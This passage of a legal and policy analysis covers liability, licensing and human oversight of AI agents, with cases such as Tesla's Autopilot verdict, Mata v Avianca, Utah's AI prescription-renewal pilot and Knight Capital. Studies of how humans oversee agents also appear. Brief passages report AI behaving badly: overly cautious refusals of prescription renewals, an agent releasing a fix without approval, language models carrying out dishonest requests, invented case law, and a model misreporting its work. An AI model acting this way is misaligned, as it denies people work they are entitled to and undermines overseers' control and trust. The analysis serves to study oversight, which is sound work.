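In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that McGee's foot was on the accelerator throughout. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports Tesla's appeal. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the features the plaintiffs wanted were not standard at the time, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for phantom hazards and cause other collisions.

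These objections are serious against the claim about braking but weaker against the claim that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. Tesla's manual already specified which roads were suitable, and federal crash investigators had recommended such safeguards to Tesla and five other carmakers. Causation is still a problem for the plaintiffs, because their experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot.

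Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the appeal as pending after those filings. A reversal could remove most or all of the award, but the case has already shown that a claim against a manufacturer can reach a jury even when the driver had a duty to supervise.

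### What carries over to software agents

A system provider could declare an operating domain for an agent. For the bug-fixing agent, the domain might be certain repositories and kinds of change, and the software would refuse to run the agent outside it. *Benavides* shows the risk of declaring a domain only in the documentation. Tasklet's unenforced rule about saved payment cards has a similar weakness.

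The handover rules may be even more useful. A rule modelled on the transition demand would require the provider to decide beforehand what the agent does when nobody answers. In IMDA's real case, where an agent released a software fix without approval, the safe response was probably to wait. The rule would also require giving a person enough time to understand the request, so an agent could not treat a minute's silence at 3 a.m. as consent.

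With a named responsible entity, victims would not have to work out whether the model, the tools or the agent's design had failed. But if the UK's requirement of good financial standing applied to agents, a startup like Shortwave could find it hard to meet. Small system providers might be forced to leave the market or partner with the large companies that supply their models.

Other parts of driving law depend on features that software agents lack. Even at level 5, the passenger chooses the destination and the car handles only the driving, whereas Heyneman's agent chose whom to approach and what to offer them. A regulator cannot easily define safe operating conditions for an agent whose task changes with every request.

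General-purpose assistants also have no equivalent of the careful and competent driver. Drivers follow the same traffic rules and do broadly the same job, so a regulator can compare a self-driving car with them. A regulator could perhaps also compare an agent that only processes refunds with competent clerks. But an assistant that books classes, negotiates sponsorships and edits code would need a different benchmark for each job.

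A car that pulls over has usually reduced the danger, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable. The agent's provider would have to work out a safe stopping point for each type of task.

Cars have number plates and compulsory insurance, so a crash victim can usually find someone to claim against. A person who loses money to an AI agent may not know who was running it, or even that an agent was involved, and the company responsible may have no insurance that covers the loss.

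## How professional regulation handles delegated work

In a regulated profession, a victim usually knows whom to hold responsible, because someone has accepted responsibility before the work starts. A lawyer may give research to an assistant, a doctor may leave a blood test to a nurse, and a broker may let a client's software send orders to an exchange. The licensed person or firm must supervise the delegated work and remains responsible for it. They must also do some tasks themselves.

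A regulator can fine a professional or take away their licence even if nobody has suffered a loss. This does not compensate the client, who normally has to sue for negligence or breach of contract. But professional rules are useful evidence in such a lawsuit, since they indicate what a careful lawyer or doctor would have done.

### Lawyers and their assistants

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that nearly every state has adopted in some form. Under Rule 5.3, a lawyer who supervises someone without a law licence must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's professional duties. A lawyer who orders or knowingly approves an assistant's misconduct is responsible for it. Partners and supervisors are also responsible if they learn of the misconduct in time to limit the damage but do nothing.

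A lawyer's responsibility under Rule 5.3 is narrower than an employer's vicarious liability. A lawyer who supervised a nonlawyer assistant properly and knew nothing of the assistant's misconduct has not broken the rule, although the client may still be able to sue the firm.

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Managers must set clear policies on the use of AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them. How much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries against a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read every contract. But lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims, because those jobs need a lawyer's own judgement. A law firm would probably be in breach if it settled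 a client's claim the way Heyneman's agent negotiated over Davos, overnight and with nobody reading the messages.

Lawyers cannot delegate their signature on a court filing. Under the federal rules, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law.

*Mata v Avianca* (2023) is the best-known case of a lawyer signing without checking. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did his research with ChatGPT and wrote a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca had not read the cases. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, and when the judge ordered copies, LoDuca filed extracts that ChatGPT had also invented.

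Yao recounts that the court found the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers and kept defending the cases after others questioned them. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, but accepted that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper. LoDuca was fined because he had signed the filing, although he had not used ChatGPT. OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, faced no penalty and was not subject to professional discipline.

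### Garfield.Law

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised a law firm that provides its services through AI. Garfield.Law helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* describes the safeguards:

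- The system cannot propose case law, where the SRA considers the risk of invented material high.
- It takes a step only if the client has approved it.
- The firm monitors the system, with closer oversight of claims in the launch period.
- Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong.
- The firm must have a minimum level of insurance.

The ban on case law would have prevented the error in *Mata*. The client's approval is probably less useful than it sounds, because a plumber chasing an invoice can confirm the amount but may not be able to tell whether the claim form sets out a valid case. The solicitors are therefore responsible for checking that. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists one of them, co-founder Philip Young, as head of both legal practice and finance.

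The SRA describes Garfield as "not autonomous". Garfield would be at about A3 on the permission scale that Zheng and colleagues describe, because a person approves each action. The SRA applied its existing rules and licensed the firm, not the software, so it did not have to decide whether software can be a lawyer.

### Medical software that advises and software that decides

American law treats some medical software differently depending on whether a clinician can check its reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption. If software fails the review test, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate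 it as a device and may require evidence of safety before sale. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions would fail because the clinician would not have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency relaxed parts of its guidance in January 2026, but the independent-review requirement is in the statute.

A language model's written explanation may be incomplete, but a doctor can still compare the recommendation with the patient's record and published guidelines. The test therefore makes more sense if "basis" means the evidence a doctor can check rather than the model's account of how it reached its answer.

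Some medical AI makes decisions without a clinician. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. A family doctor's staff can take the photographs, and the software recommends either referral to a specialist or another test in a year. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

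The company behind it, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's errors when clinics use it as directed. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that makers of autonomous medical AI should do both. The arrangement is workable partly because the system answers only one question, so an insurer can estimate from the trial how often it will be wrong. No such estimate exists for a general-purpose assistant.

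### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further by letting AI perform an act that the law reserves for licensed practitioners. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew residents' existing prescriptions. State officials waived the laws that would have prevented this, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

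The contract, signed in October 2025 and published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out how the system renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity, photographs the label on their medicine and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The system also checks a database of prescription records. It can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. It must pass complex cases to a doctor, and a patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

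Human review declines in three stages. Doctors check every decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they check every decision afterwards, and from then on they sample 5–10% of renewals each month. But the company told Fortune (2026) that the first stage covers 250 renewals for each category of medicine, which would mean much more checking. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in the first stage after seven months.

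These stages depend on the number of patients, not on how well the system performs. Under a stricter rule in a second Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

Doctronic would apparently have failed that test. In its first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company also reports 97% agreement, which counts a recommendation as sound if either the first or the second doctor accepted it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more. If it does, the earlier agreement figures will apply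 only to the previous version.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises later data journalists obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety. An error rate is hard to calculate from this without knowing how many renewals had two reviewers. The company says there have been no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state.

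### Who answers for a bad renewal

The contract weakens the usual connection between a licence and responsibility. Each renewal can carry a doctor's name, but the state has agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only role was as the named prescriber. In *Mata*, by contrast, LoDuca was accountable because he had put his name on someone else's work. Doctronic is responsible for running and monitoring the system, and injured patients keep their legal remedies against it.

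Doctronic told Fortune that it has a malpractice policy covering the AI. But liability insurance pays only what the insured company legally owes, and Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from May, proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According to Nonalgorithmic, researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine at the end of August still described terms that capped damages and denied any doctor–patient relationship.

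The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and asked the state in April to suspend it. The board argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. State officials continued the pilot and formed a working group with the board.

In its May memo, Utah's AI office replied that ordinary renewals often involve little judgement. Covering doctors approve them from a queue, and the state's pharmacists can give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. The point is fair because a new system should be compared with what patients actually get. But the office conceded that missing records matter most in chronic illness, which the pilot treats.

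Its reasoning about the drug list is less convincing. It said the list excluded medicines that need routine laboratory tests, but proposed requiring blood tests for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and for three drugs that prevent clots. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. These corrections were sensible, but doctors had to point out the problems after the launch.

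The American College of Physicians opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety. Utah has since widened its use of medical AI, though more cautiously. In October it allowed an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). It has also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

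### Brokers and automated trading

Financial regulators can limit automated systems without requiring anyone to review each decision. Some American brokers used to let clients' software send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no checks on the way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule.

A broker with access to an exchange must have automated controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. These controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so the client cannot switch them off. A narrow exception allows another broker to perform certain checks. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with these requirements.

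The rule also applies to brokers' own trading, as the case of Knight Capital shows. On 1 August 2012 this large American trading firm was using new software for the first time. A technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers, where an instruction meant for the new code triggered an old, unused function. That function did not record that customers' orders had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes Knight made some 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million. During the incident, its engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

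Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Before the market opened, its systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

Knight's software did enormous damage because it was fast and had direct access to the market, even though it was not intelligent and had no plan of its own. Neither the limit on Knight's account nor Tasklet's rule about saved payment cards was enforced. For an AI agent, a rule like 15c3-5 would require a spending limit outside the model.

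### Reasoning, acts and access as triggers

These professions use different tests to decide when duties apply. The FDA's test depends on whether a qualified person can review the reasoning. Rules on reserved work depend on the type of act, and the market access rule depends on what an automated system can reach. The table applies each test to some of the agents discussed so far.

| System | Can a qualified person check the basis first? | Is the act reserved for licensed people? | Can it act directly where it could do damage? |
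|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield, preparing a court claim | Yes, a solicitor | Yes | Only after the client approves |
| Doctronic, once doctors review only afterwards | No | Yes | Yes, it sends renewals to pharmacies |
| Bug-fixing agent with an approval step | Yes, a programmer | No | Not in the live product |
| Bug-fixing agent without that step | No | No | Yes, in the live product |
| Heyneman's agent | No | No | Yes, it can make promises to strangers |

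A test based on the type of act is the easiest to apply because nobody has to examine the software. It also covers a system like Garfield that performs a reserved act under close supervision. But it doesn't cover Heyneman's agent or the bug-fixing agent, since neither negotiating a speaking slot nor releasing code requires a licence. Legislators reserved certain jobs because of the harm one careless person could do in them. Software that does an unreserved job thousands of times a day may be more dangerous than that person, but it falls outside the test.

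Removing the approval step changes both reviewability and access, but it would not change a system's rating on Mirsky's scale or, arguably, on Feng and colleagues'. Reviewability is easier to fake, because a company can display reasons to a supervisor who has neither the time nor the training to assess them. How well people supervise software is a separate problem. A regulator can check a limit on access more directly by sending a forbidden order and seeing whether the system blocks it.

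However, a limit on access works only if every dangerous action must pass through a point where it can be stopped. Trading through brokers has such a point because exchanges accept orders only through their members. Banks could serve the same purpose for payments, and whoever controls a company's live software could do so for that software. No such point exists for promises made in ordinary messages, like the one over Davos.

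### Licensing general-purpose agents

Licensing AI agents would have some clear advantages. A victim could look up who was responsible, and the regulator could require insurance and human review at the start, then withdraw permission if the results were bad. Problems could also surface while agents were handling few cases. In Utah, doctors and officials identified risky drugs while doctors were still checking every prescription renewal.

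Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania says Utah is in effect "giving something that is not human a medical license". He and other experts want AI prescribers to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, who train for years and pass examinations first, but they do not object to AI prescribing itself (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

A general-purpose assistant has no single benchmark like the careful and competent driver, so regulators would have to examine and license it for particular jobs. Doctronic's permission already works this way, covering renewals of listed drugs but none of the company's other services. An assistant could hold one permission for processing refunds and another for renewing prescriptions, and would have to refuse any reserved work it had no permission to do. Most of its work would be unlicensed, including nearly everything Heyneman asked for.

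A more basic objection is that a general-purpose agent may have no licensed supervisor. Supervision duties work because the supervisor has the training to recognise bad work and a career to lose. Heyneman had no licence to negotiate, because nobody needs one. Shortwave's engineers do not answer to a professional regulator for the messages their product sends. If the rules required a professional to take responsibility for every agent, some might lend their names for a fee and never look at the work. Utah's protection for named prescribers comes uncomfortably close to allowing this.

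One answer is to license the company. The SRA authorised Garfield as a firm, and the SEC fined Knight, not the technician who missed a server. Regulators could require a licensed agent provider to hold capital and insurance, keep hard limits outside the model and have an executive certify them. This would address who pays without requiring a lawyer or doctor for every task. But it would be expensive for a startup, and the SRA's chief executive, Paul Philip, has warned against pulling up "the drawbridge" on services that could help people who cannot afford a solicitor.

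But licensing the company would not supply the missing judgement. A broker can cap a client's losses without understanding the client's strategy, because the risk can be measured in money. Someone supervising an agent that writes to strangers has to understand what it is promising them. A licensed company would therefore still need to employ people who can tell a good message from a bad one, or prevent its agent from making commitments at all.

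## Whether a supervising human can carry the responsibility

Companies that run agents often have a person approve the agents' actions or watch them work, and many legal rules leave much of the responsibility with that person. This arrangement protects others only if the person notices mistakes often enough. Feng and colleagues put an approver at level 4 of their scale and an observer at level 5, and the driver in *Benavides* had a duty to watch the road, but none of this shows how well people do these jobs.

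### Legal rules that rely on a person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera to a watchlist. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

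Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still have it. Article 14 also leaves open who is liable if the overseer misses something.

These duties do not apply yet. The Council of the EU (2026) approved a law amending the AI Act's timetable. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

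Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

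A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. The leading ruling on a similar problem is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score but withheld the factors and their weights, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

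The court disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Banks did so here. According to the German court that referred the case, they refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If producing the score did not count as a decision, the borrower could not find out how it was calculated, because the agency would owe her no explanation and the bank would not know.

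The same reasoning could apply to an agent that ranks job applicants for recruiters who hardly ever look below the top ten. But SCHUFA decided for itself how to process people's data, whereas many software suppliers process data only on their customers' instructions. In that case, the employer would normally remain responsible. Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals, so it does not apply to the Davos sponsorship or a faulty software release.

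The EU is revising the GDPR. A compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) would keep the prohibition, but would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own (White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The UK has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions, subject to safeguards, and treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

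Both the SCHUFA test and the UK's wording depend on what the human actually contributes. A high rate of agreement with the software is a warning sign, but it could also mean the software is usually right.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the largest published set of observations. It analyses about 500,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings.

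People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The study does not give the share of individual actions that went through automatically.

Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns (stretches of uninterrupted work), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These figures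 show that people are paying some attention, but not that they are catching dangerous actions.

Human supervision was less common on harder tasks. Among customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. The true figures are probably lower, because Anthropic used its Claude model to classify the calls and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

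Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation, and whether it stops at the right moments depends on the model's judgement.

Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Heyneman could not have tested a half-finished negotiation this way.

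Independent data on agents are scarce. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a human had to intervene. This figure describes how companies design their agents, but doesn't show whether the person who intervenes reads anything. Older evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct. But a doctor who has dismissed twenty useless warnings may well dismiss the next one even if it is important.

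### Experiments on attention

Programmers face the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer.

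One study hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

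An automated check, in which a second AI system screens each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on someone else's code and had nothing of their own to lose, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The exact catch rate may not carry over to an engineer releasing code to paying customers, but these caveats give less reason to doubt the decline over a session.

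Research on automation bias in other fields suggests that the problem extends beyond coding. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced important events. When the aid failed to announce an event shown on the gauges, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

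Training helps supervisors catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough to make them reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. Requiring a qualified supervisor, as professional regulators do, should therefore reduce errors, but a regulator can't assume that a qualified person will usually overrule the system when it is wrong.

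### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. She compares this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, except that the crumple zone protects the people inside the car, while the human protects the technology and the company behind it.

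One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, and public accounts tended to focus on the pilots. But the automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying and had handed them control at an especially difficult moment.

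A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a less clear example. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber for failing to guard against it. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors did not charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had real control, since watching the road might well have prevented the death, but Uber had designed a job that meant watching a car for hours when it rarely needed help.

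People who hear about such accidents seem inclined to blame the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical cases in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other was supposed to step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more. But when a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might not hold carmakers to adequate safety standards and that legislation might be necessary. The *Benavides* jury did hold Tesla partly liable, so the bias does not always protect the manufacturer.

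Contracts can also create a crumple zone. In IMDA's hypothetical, Company Y's terms made Alice responsible for anything unexpected the company's assistant did while she slept. A user who sees only the result cannot have approved the steps, and IMDA notes that people increasingly deal with agents through software that works in the background, which may reduce their ability to monitor or override what the agent is doing.

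### People who prefer not to know

Sympathy for the supervising human can go too far, because delegation also gives people a way to avoid responsibility for things they want done. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, which gave them a reason to lie.

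About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report. When they set only a goal, on a scale from maximising accuracy to maximising profit, between 12% and 16% were honest. A vague goal let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. In further studies using written instructions, language models carried out fully dishonest requests considerably more often than human agents did.

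The stakes were small, and cheating cost only the experimenters, so people might behave better where someone else would obviously suffer. Even so, a court should be wary of a deployer that told its sales agent to "maximise revenue" and then claims it never asked for false promises. The system provider may share the blame if its product encourages such instructions and has no step for specifying which methods are off limits.

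### What selective review requires

People may do much better when they have less to review, so the poor results for routine approval do not show that human review is useless. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Users are evidently reading the plans, though they may often reject one because they want something different, not because it is unsafe.

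The *MASAI* trial, which randomised about 80,000 women in Sweden, gives better evidence (Lång et al., 2023). It compared the usual practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram with a system in which AI first scored the images for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. With the scores to guide their attention, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 244 cancers, against 203 in the other group.

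Selective review of agents first requires a way to pick out the important actions. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of its customers' tool calls as irreversible, so requiring approval for those alone would interrupt people far less than requiring it for everything. But software may not recognise a promise like the one over Davos as important, in which case the reviewer would never see it.

The reviewer also needs enough information, expertise and time to judge the action, and the freedom to refuse it. If nobody answers, the agent should wait or stop safely.

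Finally, the company should measure whether its reviewers catch errors. Airport security services do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The company could occasionally insert a harmless but obviously wrong request among the real ones and record how many reviewers refuse it. If only one in seven does, as in Anthropic's experiment, the company can hardly present its approval step as a serious safeguard.

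Anthropic opposes any legal requirement that humans approve every action, and thinks the legal test should be whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its evidence does support the case against requiring approval for every action. The evidence that monitoring can replace approval is weaker, because the study counted interruptions and did not measure how much harm they prevented.

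### When approval should shift responsibility

An approval should shift responsibility only for what the approver could realistically have judged and stopped. Suppose the bug-fixing agent shows a programmer that its fix failed a safety test, and the programmer releases the fix anyway. The system provider has a good argument that it should not pay for any resulting damage. The programmer's employer, as deployer, does not have the same argument against a customer who suffers damage, because employers are normally responsible for their employees' mistakes. The employer also should not be able to pass the loss on to the programmer if it expected the programmer to make a hundred such approvals a day.

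A consumer's approval should count for less. If Heyneman had clicked "yes" on a clear message that the agent was about to commit him to 24,000 Swiss francs, he could hardly complain to the provider about the bill. But Alice's approval should not defeat the claims of strangers whose documents leaked, since they agreed to nothing and she could not have assessed the risk to them.

A person's approval should give a company little or no protection if the request did not disclose the consequence that caused the harm, or if the request was one of dozens that nobody could have read properly. The same usually applies to a consumer's general "always allow" permission. A model developer should also stay responsible for a hidden fault in its model, such as a tendency to misreport what it has done, because nobody approving the agent's actions could have seen it.

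Since the companies hold the records, it would be reasonable to make them prove that an approval was meaningful. They could show how many requests the reviewer received that day, how long the reviewer spent on the one in question, and how often reviewers rejected requests with deliberately inserted errors.

Some providers will soon have few human approvals to cite in their defense. In August 2026 Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans. If the check lets a damaging action through, the provider cannot blame a user who was never asked to approve it, and a court would have to consider how good the check was. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If a software company ignores this advice and lets its agent release fixes unsupervised, an injured customer would have useful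 evidence of negligence.

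## Long-horizon planning as a trigger for duties

When nobody approves each action, an agent can make a long series of decisions before anyone sees a result. Long-horizon planning, the ability to plan and carry out a long task, is therefore an obvious candidate for a trigger for legal duties.

An agent can take many steps without planning. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) contrasts planning with step-by-step reasoning, where a model picks whatever looks best at each moment and may commit early to something it cannot undo. For example, an agent moving a company's records to a new system might delete each old file right after copying it because that looks tidy, then find that the new system cannot read the copies. An agent that planned ahead would test whether the new system could read the copies before deleting the old files.

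A long plan is also different from a long unattended run. An agent that checks a mailbox every minute for a month runs for a long time but hardly plans. Another agent may finish a programmer's full day of work in an hour or two. Heyneman's agent negotiated overnight, but it presumably spent much of the night waiting for replies, and the same work might have taken a human assistant only a couple of hours.

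### How METR measures the task horizon

The best-known measure comes from the evaluation group METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as identifying the file most likely to contain a password, take a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

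METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Where it had no usable times, its researchers estimated them. Each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

The next step is to fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it in terms of doublings of task length. Slightly rearranged, their formula is:

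ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, and the slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. So h is the 50% task horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling has an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.3, so 8 hours has to be halved about 2.3 times to reach the 80% horizon.

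Now suppose a statute covered any model with a horizon above 4 hours.

| Success rate the statute uses | The model's horizon | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | Yes |
| 65% | 3.9 hours | No, by a few minutes |
| 80% | 1.6 hours | No |
| 95% | 16 minutes | No |

Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, could complete tasks that take people 59 minutes with 50% success, but only tasks that take about 15 minutes with 80% success.

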